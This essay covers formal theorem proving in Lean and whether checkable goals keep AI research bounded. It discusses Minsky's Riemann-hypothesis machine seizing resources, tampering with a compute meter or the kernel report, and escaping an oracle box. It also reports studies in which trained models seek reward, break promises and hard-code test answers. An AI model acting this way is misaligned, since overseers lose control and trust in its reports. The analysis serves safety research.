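# AI mathematics and formal theorem proving: whether goals that can be checked keep research bounded

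## What a checkable proof is, and three ways research can be bounded

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematics in a language so precise that a computer can check every step of a proof. For decades a small community of specialists did this slowly and by hand, but AI models now do much of it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February 2026 it was hard to get a model to translate a research paper into such a language, and the resulting code was poor. By November he was offering instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model do it. AI models also find new proofs, some for questions that had been open for decades.

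Theorem proving bears on AI safety because a theorem gives research a definite end. Someone trying to prove a precisely stated theorem has succeeded once a checker accepts the proof, whereas a historian or a chemist can always look further, and colleagues may disagree about whether a result stands. It would be reassuring if such goals also kept the work itself small, so that an AI system answered a question and stopped. Whether they do depends on which kind of limit is meant, and people easily confuse several.

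### Formal statements and formal proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, for readers who can fill in the gaps. In the twentieth century, logicians showed that a small set of axioms and rules can reconstruct "most if not all conventional proof methods", as Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, puts it. A formal statement is a mathematical claim written in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it. A formal proof is a finite text in that language, in which every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier results.

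In *Notes on Unprovable Statements*, Trevisan and Williams (2011) say that a proof must be checkable, meaning that a program can decide whether an alleged proof of a given statement is valid. Without this condition, they point out, one could invent a system that proves every true statement by accepting "it's trivial" as a valid proof of each.

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks every step. The user has to supply the proof, whereas an automated theorem prover takes only a statement and either finds a proof or fails (van Doorn 2024, *The internals of Lean*). Most recent AI mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Formalization is the work of rewriting an ordinary statement or proof in a language like Lean's. Mathematicians who formalize in Lean can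 usually build on Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and proved theorems. According to Taylor, Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of what graduate students learn, and some research topics.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof. In words: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
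  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

- `theorem and_commutative` opens the theorem and gives it a name.
- `(p q : Prop)` lets p and q stand for any two propositions.
- `(h : p ∧ q)` is the hypothesis. The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is a name for a proof that p and q both hold.
- `q ∧ p`, after the colon, is the conclusion.
- `:=` marks the end of the statement and the start of the proof.
- `And.right h` extracts from h a proof of q, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins the two in that order.

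Lean treats a proposition as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression after `:=` and compares it with the conclusion. In the example, h has type p ∧ q, so `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p. Joining them in that order gives an object of type q ∧ p, which matches the conclusion. If the halves were swapped, the expression would have type p ∧ q and Lean would reject it, even though the theorem is true.

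Two details of Lean's design guard against accidents. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean processes the whole statement before the proof, so an edit to the proof cannot unintentionally change what the theorem states. The second detail concerns unfinished proofs, in which an author may write the word `sorry` in place of a missing piece. Lean's textbook says that `sorry` "magically produces a proof of anything". Lean warns about it, and a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals any `sorry` in the results the theorem depends on.

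Long proofs would be too tedious to write in this raw form, so users give short commands, called tactics, which run programs that build the full expression. Those programs are large and can contain mistakes, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid, checks the finished expression. The guide *What is the kernel?* traces this idea to the de Bruijn criterion, under which a reader who wants to believe the result needs to trust only the program that checks the proof, however complicated the search for it was. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model produced the proof.

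The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version. Carneiro (2024) built a second checker, *Lean4Lean*, that can re-check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. A second checker is useful because kernels have occasionally contained errors.

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will pass the kernel, so this mistake does no harm, but one that made the statement true and easy to prove would be more dangerous.

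### Checking a proof and finding one

In any formal system that meets the condition of Trevisan and Williams, checking a given proof always ends. The proof is a finite text, and a program can read it and return a yes or a no. Checking can still take considerable computing resources. When the AI company Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, some 13 million lines of code, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the length of the proof and the nature of the job were known before he began.

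Unlike checking a proof, searching for one may never end. The crudest method is to have a program write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one proves the statement. The program will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and its failure so far never shows which is the case. Having the program also search for a proof of the statement's negation helps a little, but it may still never stop, because the axioms cannot settle some questions either way.

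The method is also too slow to be practical. The proof in the example above is 36 characters long, and with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10⁷² strings of that length. Real provers, human and artificial, search far more cleverly, but they have the same difficulty about stopping.

That difficulty would go away if one knew how long to search. Suppose a computable function f set a limit based on a statement's length, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. "Computable" means that some program, given n, calculates f(n) and stops. One could then proceed as follows.

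1. Take any statement S, count its symbols to get n, and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of up to f(n) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check each string to see whether it is a proof of S. Every check ends, so the whole list ends.
4. If one of the strings is a proof, S is provable. If none is, S has no proof of any length, because a provable statement of n symbols would have had one on the list.

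This program would decide, for every statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do. Turing (1936) proved this for the standard logic of his day in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, and credited Alonzo Church with reaching similar conclusions. So the function f does not exist.

Church and Turing's result holds because proofs can describe computations. Trevisan and Williams consider formal systems that can express the statement "M accepts w" for any program M and any input w, meaning that M stops on w with the answer yes. If M does accept w, the record of its run amounts to a proof of the statement. If M does not, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide, for every program and every input, whether the program accepts. No such method can exist, because one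 could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction.

This conclusion is strong because computable functions can grow extremely fast. In the chapter *Speed-up* of *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, Smith (2013) uses the same bounded search to prove the result for primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before each loop begins. These functions include the tower 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on, with n twos. Some provable statement therefore has no proof within the limit that the tower sets for it, and the step-by-step argument above extends this to every computable function.

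Proof length does have a bound in a purely mathematical sense. There are finitely many statements of n symbols, and each provable one has a shortest proof, so the longest of these shortest proofs has a definite length. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, constructs an explicit upper bound on that length from the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops. No program can compute that function, so nobody can use the bound to decide when to give up searching for a proof.

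The argument rules out a general method for calculating, from the length of a statement, a budget sufficient to prove it. It does not make it less likely that a particular famous conjecture has a two-page proof that everyone has missed. Mathematicians who estimate that a problem will take five years, and companies that estimate how much computing power it will need, are relying on experience with similar problems.

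### Bounded goals, bounded means and bounded agendas

The gap between checking a proof and finding one is one reason to use the word "bounded" carefully. Research can be bounded in its goals, its inputs, or the questions it takes up.

A bounded goal is one that somebody can achieve completely. Returning a library book is a bounded goal, but keeping a house clean is not. In mathematics, proving that there are infinitely many primes is bounded, and Lean's website displays a short formal proof. The proof takes any whole number n, multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to n, and adds 1. The result has a prime factor, as every whole number above 1 does. That factor must be larger than n, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. So there is always a larger prime. Once Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, no work remains on that goal, although someone could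 go on studying primes for a lifetime.

Bounded means are limits on the time, computing power and actions that go into pursuing a goal. A cook who has an hour and must use what is already in the kitchen works with bounded means. Gödel (1956) gives a mathematical example in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He observed that one can easily build a machine that decides, for any formula F and any number n, whether F has a proof n symbols long. The limit on length makes the search finite, so it ends whether or not a proof turns up. Gödel asked how the number of steps grows with n on the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could entirely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would pick n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". Even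 then, the machine would not have shown that F is unprovable, and someone would have decided that the search had gone on long enough.

A bounded agenda is a fixed list of questions. A census worker who may ask only the questions on the printed form has a bounded agenda. So does a student whose only task is to prove the 25 identities about "and", "or" and "not" listed in Lean's textbook. A research mathematician usually has no such list, and deciding what to ask is a good part of the job.

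A task can have any one of these without the others. The tasks in the first three rows below each have exactly one, and the task in the last row has two.

| Task | Bounded goal | Bounded means | Bounded agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove any ten new theorems, with no limit on time or machines | Yes | No | No |
| Learn as much as possible about primes in a month, on one computer | No | Yes | No |
| Keep finding larger primes, with no limit on time or machines | No | No | Yes |
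| Prove one named conjecture, with no limit on time or machines | Yes | No | Yes |

The search for larger primes is limited to a single question, but it will never finish because there are infinitely many primes. Proving the ten theorems has a clear end, but whoever does it may explore any area of mathematics along the way.

Even proving one named conjecture, which looks like the most contained task in the table, can require definitions and theorems that the conjecture does not mention. Somebody else has fixed the question and a machine can recognise the answer, but the statement does not specify how much theory the proof will need. The statement about primes involves only numbers and the definition of a prime. Its proof also includes a definition of the factorial (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) and three smaller theorems, one of which is that every number above 1 has a prime factor.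 In a harder proof, these additions can grow into a theory of their own.

A check on the finished proof also doesn't restrict what anyone did to obtain it. The kernel would accept a correct proof found on stolen computers. Running the check can itself require precautions, because a Lean file may contain programs as well as proofs. Lean's reference manual warns that such programs "can perform arbitrary actions when run", and recommends building proofs from untrusted sources in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Buzzard used a sandbox for Anthropic's 13 million lines before compiling them, reasoning that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The sandbox, not the proof check, limited what the code could do, and somebody had to think of adding it.

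An AI system working on mathematics therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether a checkable target limits the means of reaching it (the time, computing power and actions used). The result on proof length rules out a general guarantee, but it concerns the worst case, and only actual projects can show how much actual theorems require. The second is whether the freedom to choose targets makes the work open-ended again. A proof assistant checks whatever statement somebody submits, and it contains no rule about which statement should come next or when to stop submitting them.

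## A thought experiment: the machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis

Long before AI could prove hard theorems, writers on AI safety used proving the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a harmless request that ends badly. Bernhard Riemann published the conjecture, which is about where a particular function equals zero, in 1859. It has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and it stayed open until an AI proved it in November 2026.

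Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report the remark in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* pairs it with a better-known example, a machine programmed to make as many paper clips as possible. The paper-clip machine never stops because it could always make one more clip. Minsky's example suggests that a machine might take over Earth's resources even when its goal is bounded, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is.

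Later versions extend to the whole solar system. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry says the idea "possibly" comes from Minsky and refers readers to a fuller discussion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Nick Bostrom used the solar-system version in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of an agent turning whatever it can reach into equipment for a modest-sounding goal.

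### The premises

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks the book's central argument into named theses. The Riemann example relies on three of them and on two further assumptions about how the machine chooses.

1. **Orthogonality.** Cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals, so a machine could be brilliant and care about nothing except one conjecture.
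2. **Instrumental convergence.** Some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine looking for a proof would benefit from more computers, more energy and freedom from interruption.
3. **Superpower.** The machine has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control.
4. **Maximization.** The machine picks whichever plan gives the highest chance of success, and nothing else counts for or against a plan.
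5. **No saturation.** Extra resources always raise that chance a little, even when the machine already has a proof.

Together these premises imply that the machine takes everything it can. Orthogonality is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible, although it doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine. Without superpower, the machine would have the same motive but less ability to act on it. Most of the dispute is about maximization. Some arithmetic shows why the no-saturation premise holds, although it looks like the weakest of the four because a computer-checked proof seems to leave nothing more to do.

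### What the machine gains from one more computer

Suppose the machine scores 1 if it produces a correct proof and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then simply its probability of success. Suppose also that a proof exists, and that each computer, running for a year, has an independent 10% chance of finding it. All n computers fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of success is

P(n) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

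One computer gives a chance of 0.1, ten give 0.651, and 44 give 0.990. Adding a computer to the first n raises the chance by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If using more computers carries no penalty, the machine always chooses n + 1 of them over n.

Now suppose the machine has found a proof and is 99.9% confident that it is correct. If the proof contains an error, more checking may reveal it in time for the machine to repair it. Suppose one computer working for a year would find and repair nine out of ten such errors. The machine's confidence would then rise from 0.999 to 0.9999, and its expected score by 0.0009. Another year would add 0.00009. If computers are free, the machine will keep checking year after year, because each year adds something to its expected score.

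A proof assistant greatly reduces the remaining doubt but doesn't remove it, because the kernel, the hardware or the formal statement could still be faulty. The machine might also doubt its own record of having run the check. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that has to produce exactly one million paper clips, which can never be completely sure it has counted correctly and so goes on counting. A maximizer with free resources will act on any doubt, however small.

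The calculation changes if each computer-year subtracts something from the score. The table uses a charge of 0.0001.

| Use of one more computer-year | Gain in expected score | Worth a charge of 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|
| 1st computer in the search | 0.1 | Yes |
| 66th computer in the search | 0.000106 | Yes |
| 67th computer in the search | 0.000096 | No |
| Checking, from 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.0009 | Yes |
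| Checking, from 0.9999 to 0.99999 | 0.00009 | No |

The machine builds 66 computers, which give it a 99.9% chance of finding a proof. If it finds one and is 99.9% sure the proof is correct, it runs one round of checking and stops. In general, with a charge of c, it stops adding computers once it has built n of them and 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ is below c, and it stops checking when nine-tenths of its remaining doubt is below c.

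The machine's expected computer use also has a ceiling that does not depend on the 10% figure. The proof is worth at most 1, and the machine can score 0 by doing nothing, so it will never choose a plan that it expects to use more than 1/c computer-years. Here the ceiling is 10,000 computer-years, however hard the theorem is. This is consistent with the earlier result on proof length, because the charge makes the machine give up eventually, even if it hasn't found a proof.

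So a penalty can limit the means the machine uses, but a person has to choose it well. Ten thousand computers would be unremarkable if they were laptops, but would strain the world's electricity supply if they were large data centres. A penalty of one trillionth per computer-year raises the ceiling to a trillion computer-years. The penalty also limits only what it measures, so a machine penalized only for computing time can bully mathematicians into helping without lowering its score. And if it can reach the meter that records its computing time, changing the reading is an easier way to reduce the penalty than using fewer computers.

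### Why "good enough" may not help

Another remedy is to tell the machine to accept any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success instead of maximizing that chance. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. It removes the pressure to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and a machine that already has a well-checked proof would have no reason to continue.

But the rule only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable. Renting 44 computers for a year and seizing every computer on Earth both pass, and nothing in the rule favours the smaller plan. Which one the machine carries out depends on the order in which it generates them, or on some other design feature that nobody mentioned when setting the threshold.

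The threshold can even rule out the modest plans. If the problem is harder than expected and all lawful approaches together give a 60% chance of success, a machine required to reach 99% has to go beyond lawful approaches. A person in that position would normally lower the threshold or report failure, but the designers would have to build that option into the machine.

Asking for the cheapest plan that reaches 99% does pick out the 44 computers. But then the limit comes from minimizing cost, so the earlier difficulties about what the cost measures return.

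### Research as a series of bounded tasks

Eric Drexler rejects the thought experiment's picture of the machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he points out that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent with a utility function, a score over outcomes like the one used above. Researchers first developed that abstraction as "an idealized model of human decision makers", not as a description of how engineers build AI.

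In a 2018 talk published on the Effective Altruism website, Drexler describes AI systems as performing tasks, or services, "in bounded time with bounded resources". He treats research the same way. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

On his approach, a project to settle the Riemann hypothesis might be split among several programs, none of which is told to settle the whole hypothesis by any means available. One program suggests intermediate results that could be useful. A second gets an hour on a hundred computers to try to prove one of them, then returns a proof or reports that it has none. A kernel checks any proof it returns. A third program estimates what another week of work would achieve, and the people in charge use the estimate to decide whether to pay for that week.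 The proving program would gain nothing by taking over the power grid, because its job ends after an hour whatever happens.

Drexler argues that this reply does not depend on making AI less capable. In the slides he says that the "C" in comprehensive AI services takes the place of the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. A set of services that can develop new services whenever somebody needs one is general as a whole, and it can even automate the improvement of AI. Anyone who wanted the theorem could therefore get it from such services without building Minsky's machine.

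The difference between producing an accepted proof and wanting the world to contain one also supports the reply. A chess program, for example, receives a position and returns a move within its time limit, and its designers prefer versions whose moves win more games. It ranks only chess moves, so unplugging its opponent's computer is not among its options. A theorem prover can work the same way, taking a formal statement as input and returning a text. Designers may search very hard for a prover whose texts pass the kernel, and the resulting prover can be excellent at proofs and still have no preferences about how many computers exist. On this view, the argument for the catastrophe goes wrong at maximization, because it treats a standard for judging outputs as a desire about the world.

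However, the same request can be given to different kinds of system. A prover that only returns text is easy to classify. A model that can also write and run programs, use the internet and rent machines is harder to classify, because for it an accepted proof is a state of the world that it can bring about in many ways, some of which have nothing to do with mathematics. It could find a proof, or it could tamper with the program that reports the kernel's result.

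Limiting each budget doesn't necessarily limit the total. A committee could approve another week's budget every week for a century, and people would then be responsible for open-ended spending on a bounded goal. If the committee hands its decisions to a program and tells it to get the hypothesis settled, the project as a whole becomes something like Minsky's machine. Drexler can answer that allocating a budget is also a task, and that the program should divide up next week's money while somebody else sets the total. That works as long as somebody keeps setting the total. In Drexler's design, the bound comes from the people who set the budget, and it makes little difference that a machine can check the theorem.

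### An oracle that only reports which theorems have proofs

One could also restrict the machine's output. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, discusses this in a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.

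Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob doubts that its builders could make this a stable goal, so Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link. Bob suggests that the AI might manipulate the radio waves, or the person who reads the answers. Alice cuts the answers to a few bits and controls their timing. Bob replies that if she asks which of two policies is better, even a one-bit answer could steer the future the wrong way.

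In Alice's last design, the machine outputs proofs of theorems that people selected in advance. A verifier checks the proofs and prints 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the verifier. No one reads the proofs. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

It might work because the verifier returns a 1 only if it receives a valid proof, whatever the machine's motives. A 0 is much less informative: perhaps no proof exists, the machine failed to find one, or it held one back. A hostile machine could therefore turn a 1 into a 0, but never the reverse. Checking makes the setup safer because people can use the result without trusting the machine. The sealed chamber is what limits the machine's actions, as the sandbox did in Buzzard's case.

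Bob accepts the design but complains that it is "useless". Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF, and Bob asks how that would save the world. His question reflects the aim of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want AI that could help humanity survive the arrival of more dangerous AI. By that standard, general progress in mathematics contributes little. Bob grants that such a box would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but says his own would have gained a week or a month, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

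The complaint matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true. A mathematician would object instead that the design destroys the proof and keeps only a yes-or-no answer, when the methods in a proof are often more valuable than the answer. But Bob's remark about thinking up theorems applies well beyond his own field, since the oracle works only on a bounded set of questions that people have to supply.

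Alice finally suggests letting the machine propose theorems as well, such as a framework for building AI together with a proof of some property of it. Bob worries that the machine could hide a flaw in the framework that later lets it take over. The proof might be valid, but the danger would be in the definitions or the choice of which property to prove. Whoever chooses the statements influences what people build with them, and the verifier cannot judge that choice. The design was safe because its questions were fixed, and letting the machine choose its own questions makes it more useful but removes that protection.

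### Whether trained models resemble the imagined machine

Minsky, Bostrom and Drexler reasoned about machines that did not exist. Developers now train models for mathematics and programming partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader might be a set of software tests or a proof assistant.

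Training of this kind rewards accepted answers, but it doesn't determine what the model will aim at. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. A model that learns from graded proofs might come to aim at proving theorems or at getting the grader to accept its answers, or it might learn only a collection of useful habits.

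Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

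1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and papers about a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and human users prefer the opposite. One such choice was between two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact expression called a comprehension or an explicit loop.
2. They produced a second collection with the preferences swapped.
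3. They trained one copy of the same model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict between the two authorities matters because in early trials, where the documents described only one authority's taste, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please the user. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the researchers used training documents instead of a line in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a line or recognise it as a test.

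To test whether the method measured the right thing, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version most strongly favoured the authority it was trained to please. The team also measured a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

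The main results come from snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, which suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

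Another test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could not finish without that tool. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

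Comparing copies of one model is a sound way to show that beliefs about the grader caused these large effects. The effects hold for programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The snapshots also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more reward-seeking, but it does not always do so.

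The variety of the training may make the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As an invented example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there has 100,000 chances to earn reward, as many as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick has only 100 chances, while the general strategy still has 100,000.

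In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking could be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training was diverse enough. A trait can spread this way even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average level. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In a small simulation, the reward depended on the quality of an action and ignored a second trait. The second trait still spread when it was correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative, closely following the equation. Mathematical training could likewise make reward-seeking more common if models that think about the grader happen to score better.

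A reward-seeking model, which aims to pass the check, would accept a faulty checker, whereas Bostrom's machine would distrust one because it aims to settle the hypothesis. Formal mathematics has an advantage here over most other work, because the model can pass only with an actual proof if the formal statement is right and the model cannot interfere with the check. But a model that aims for a high score could still have reason to seek more computers or wider access to improve it.

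The experiments also don't show how far a model would go, since they measured coding style and broken promises and offered no chance to seize resources on a large scale. Models sometimes go beyond what their developers allow. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents went outside the limits set for them in a scored cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs "routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks", for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into their code, but calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent". Minsky's machine, by contrast, pursues one aim consistently in every action. A model needs much less consistency than that to exceed a budget, and the budget has to hold even if the model would score better without it.

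## Olympiad problems: fixed questions under a time limit

The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) fix the questions and the time limit before anyone starts. Each July, several hundred contestants under 20 receive six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). They work on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

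The International Mathematical Olympiad began in 1959 and has more recently become a "grand challenge in machine learning", according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The problems are new every year, so a model cannot simply recall the solutions. Chen (2026) points out in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that contestants have to write complete proofs, unlike in exams that judge only the final answer. The mathematics is also elementary. According to *LEAP* (2026), which presents 60 olympiad-style problems in Lean, this keeps solutions in that language fairly short because nobody has to formalize a modern theory first.

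Unlike open questions, Olympiad problems are known to be solvable. The committee that chooses them has seen solutions and expects a talented teenager to be able to find one in an afternoon. This puts a rough limit on how far the search has to go, which no program can calculate for theorems in general.

### AlphaProof's training and its 2024 score

Google DeepMind tried two systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, attempted the rest. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

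AlphaProof learns by practice, so it needed many formal problems, but people had written few. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems from English into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of lecture slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, attributes the increase to variations in wording and logic. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. In the competition, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, and people translated the six problems by hand.

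A Lean proof in progress has a list of goals still to prove, and each tactic changes the list. AlphaProof treats this as a game, as Rigby explains in *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by one of the researchers. Tactics are the moves, and the player wins when no goals remain. The method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof builds a tree of partial proofs by repeating three steps.

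1. Start from the original statement and follow the most promising tactics to a partial proof that still needs exploring.
2. Have the language model suggest tactics to try there, run them in Lean, and add the results to the tree.
3. Revise the estimates of how promising each partial proof on that path is.

Boulay and colleagues' slides give the reward for each move as −1. This favours short proofs, since a proof that takes 12 tactics scores −12 and one that takes 30 scores −30.

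Theorem proving required a change to the search used for chess, because some tactics split a goal into several that the prover must all prove. For example, to prove the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 by induction, one shows that it holds for n = 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. AlphaProof marks such a split with a special point in the search tree and passes back the score of the harder half. If the first half needs one more tactic and the second needs six, the score passed back is −6, so an easy half can't raise the score of a split whose other half is hopeless.

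When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the training process uses it to improve the language model, which can then suggest better tactics for harder problems. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the competition. Nobody had to read the proofs, because Lean checked them. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) also trained their model with Lean's verdicts as the reward. A model trained this way may come to aim at the reward itself, as OpenAI's o3 increasingly did in programming.

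During the competition, AlphaProof continued training on the contest problems themselves. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them, learned from its successes and returned to the original. According to Google DeepMind, it repeated this process "until a full solution could be found". Rute (2024), summarising an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, gives examples of variations such as proving the claim only for even numbers, only for fractions, or only for numbers below some limit. The system made these small conjectures itself, but each was meant to help solve a problem that someone else had set.

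The systems solved four of the six problems, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. The problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had a formal version, but the slowest solution took up to three days, which is eight times as long as a contestant has for the whole exam.

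### Guessing the answer before proving it

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to find all the numbers or functions with some property and prove that the list is complete, rather than stating a theorem to prove. Four of the six problems in 2024 were of this kind. Myers (2025) notes in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems in 2025 were too.

The second problem of 2024 is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stays the same as n goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both.

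The natural way to begin is to try small numbers.

| Pair (a, b) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35 |

The pair (1, 1) settles at once, the next pair alternates, and (2, 2) grows without end. Someone who stopped at n = 4 might think that (2, 3) had settled on 1, but at n = 5 the value jumps to 35. Trying more pairs turns up no further successes, so a reasonable guess is that (1, 1) is the only one. Now there is something to prove, and one can write it in Lean:

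```
theorem imo_2024_p2 (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    (∃ g N : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ N →
      Nat.gcd (a ^ n + b) (b ^ n + a) = g)
    ↔ (a = 1 ∧ b = 1)
```
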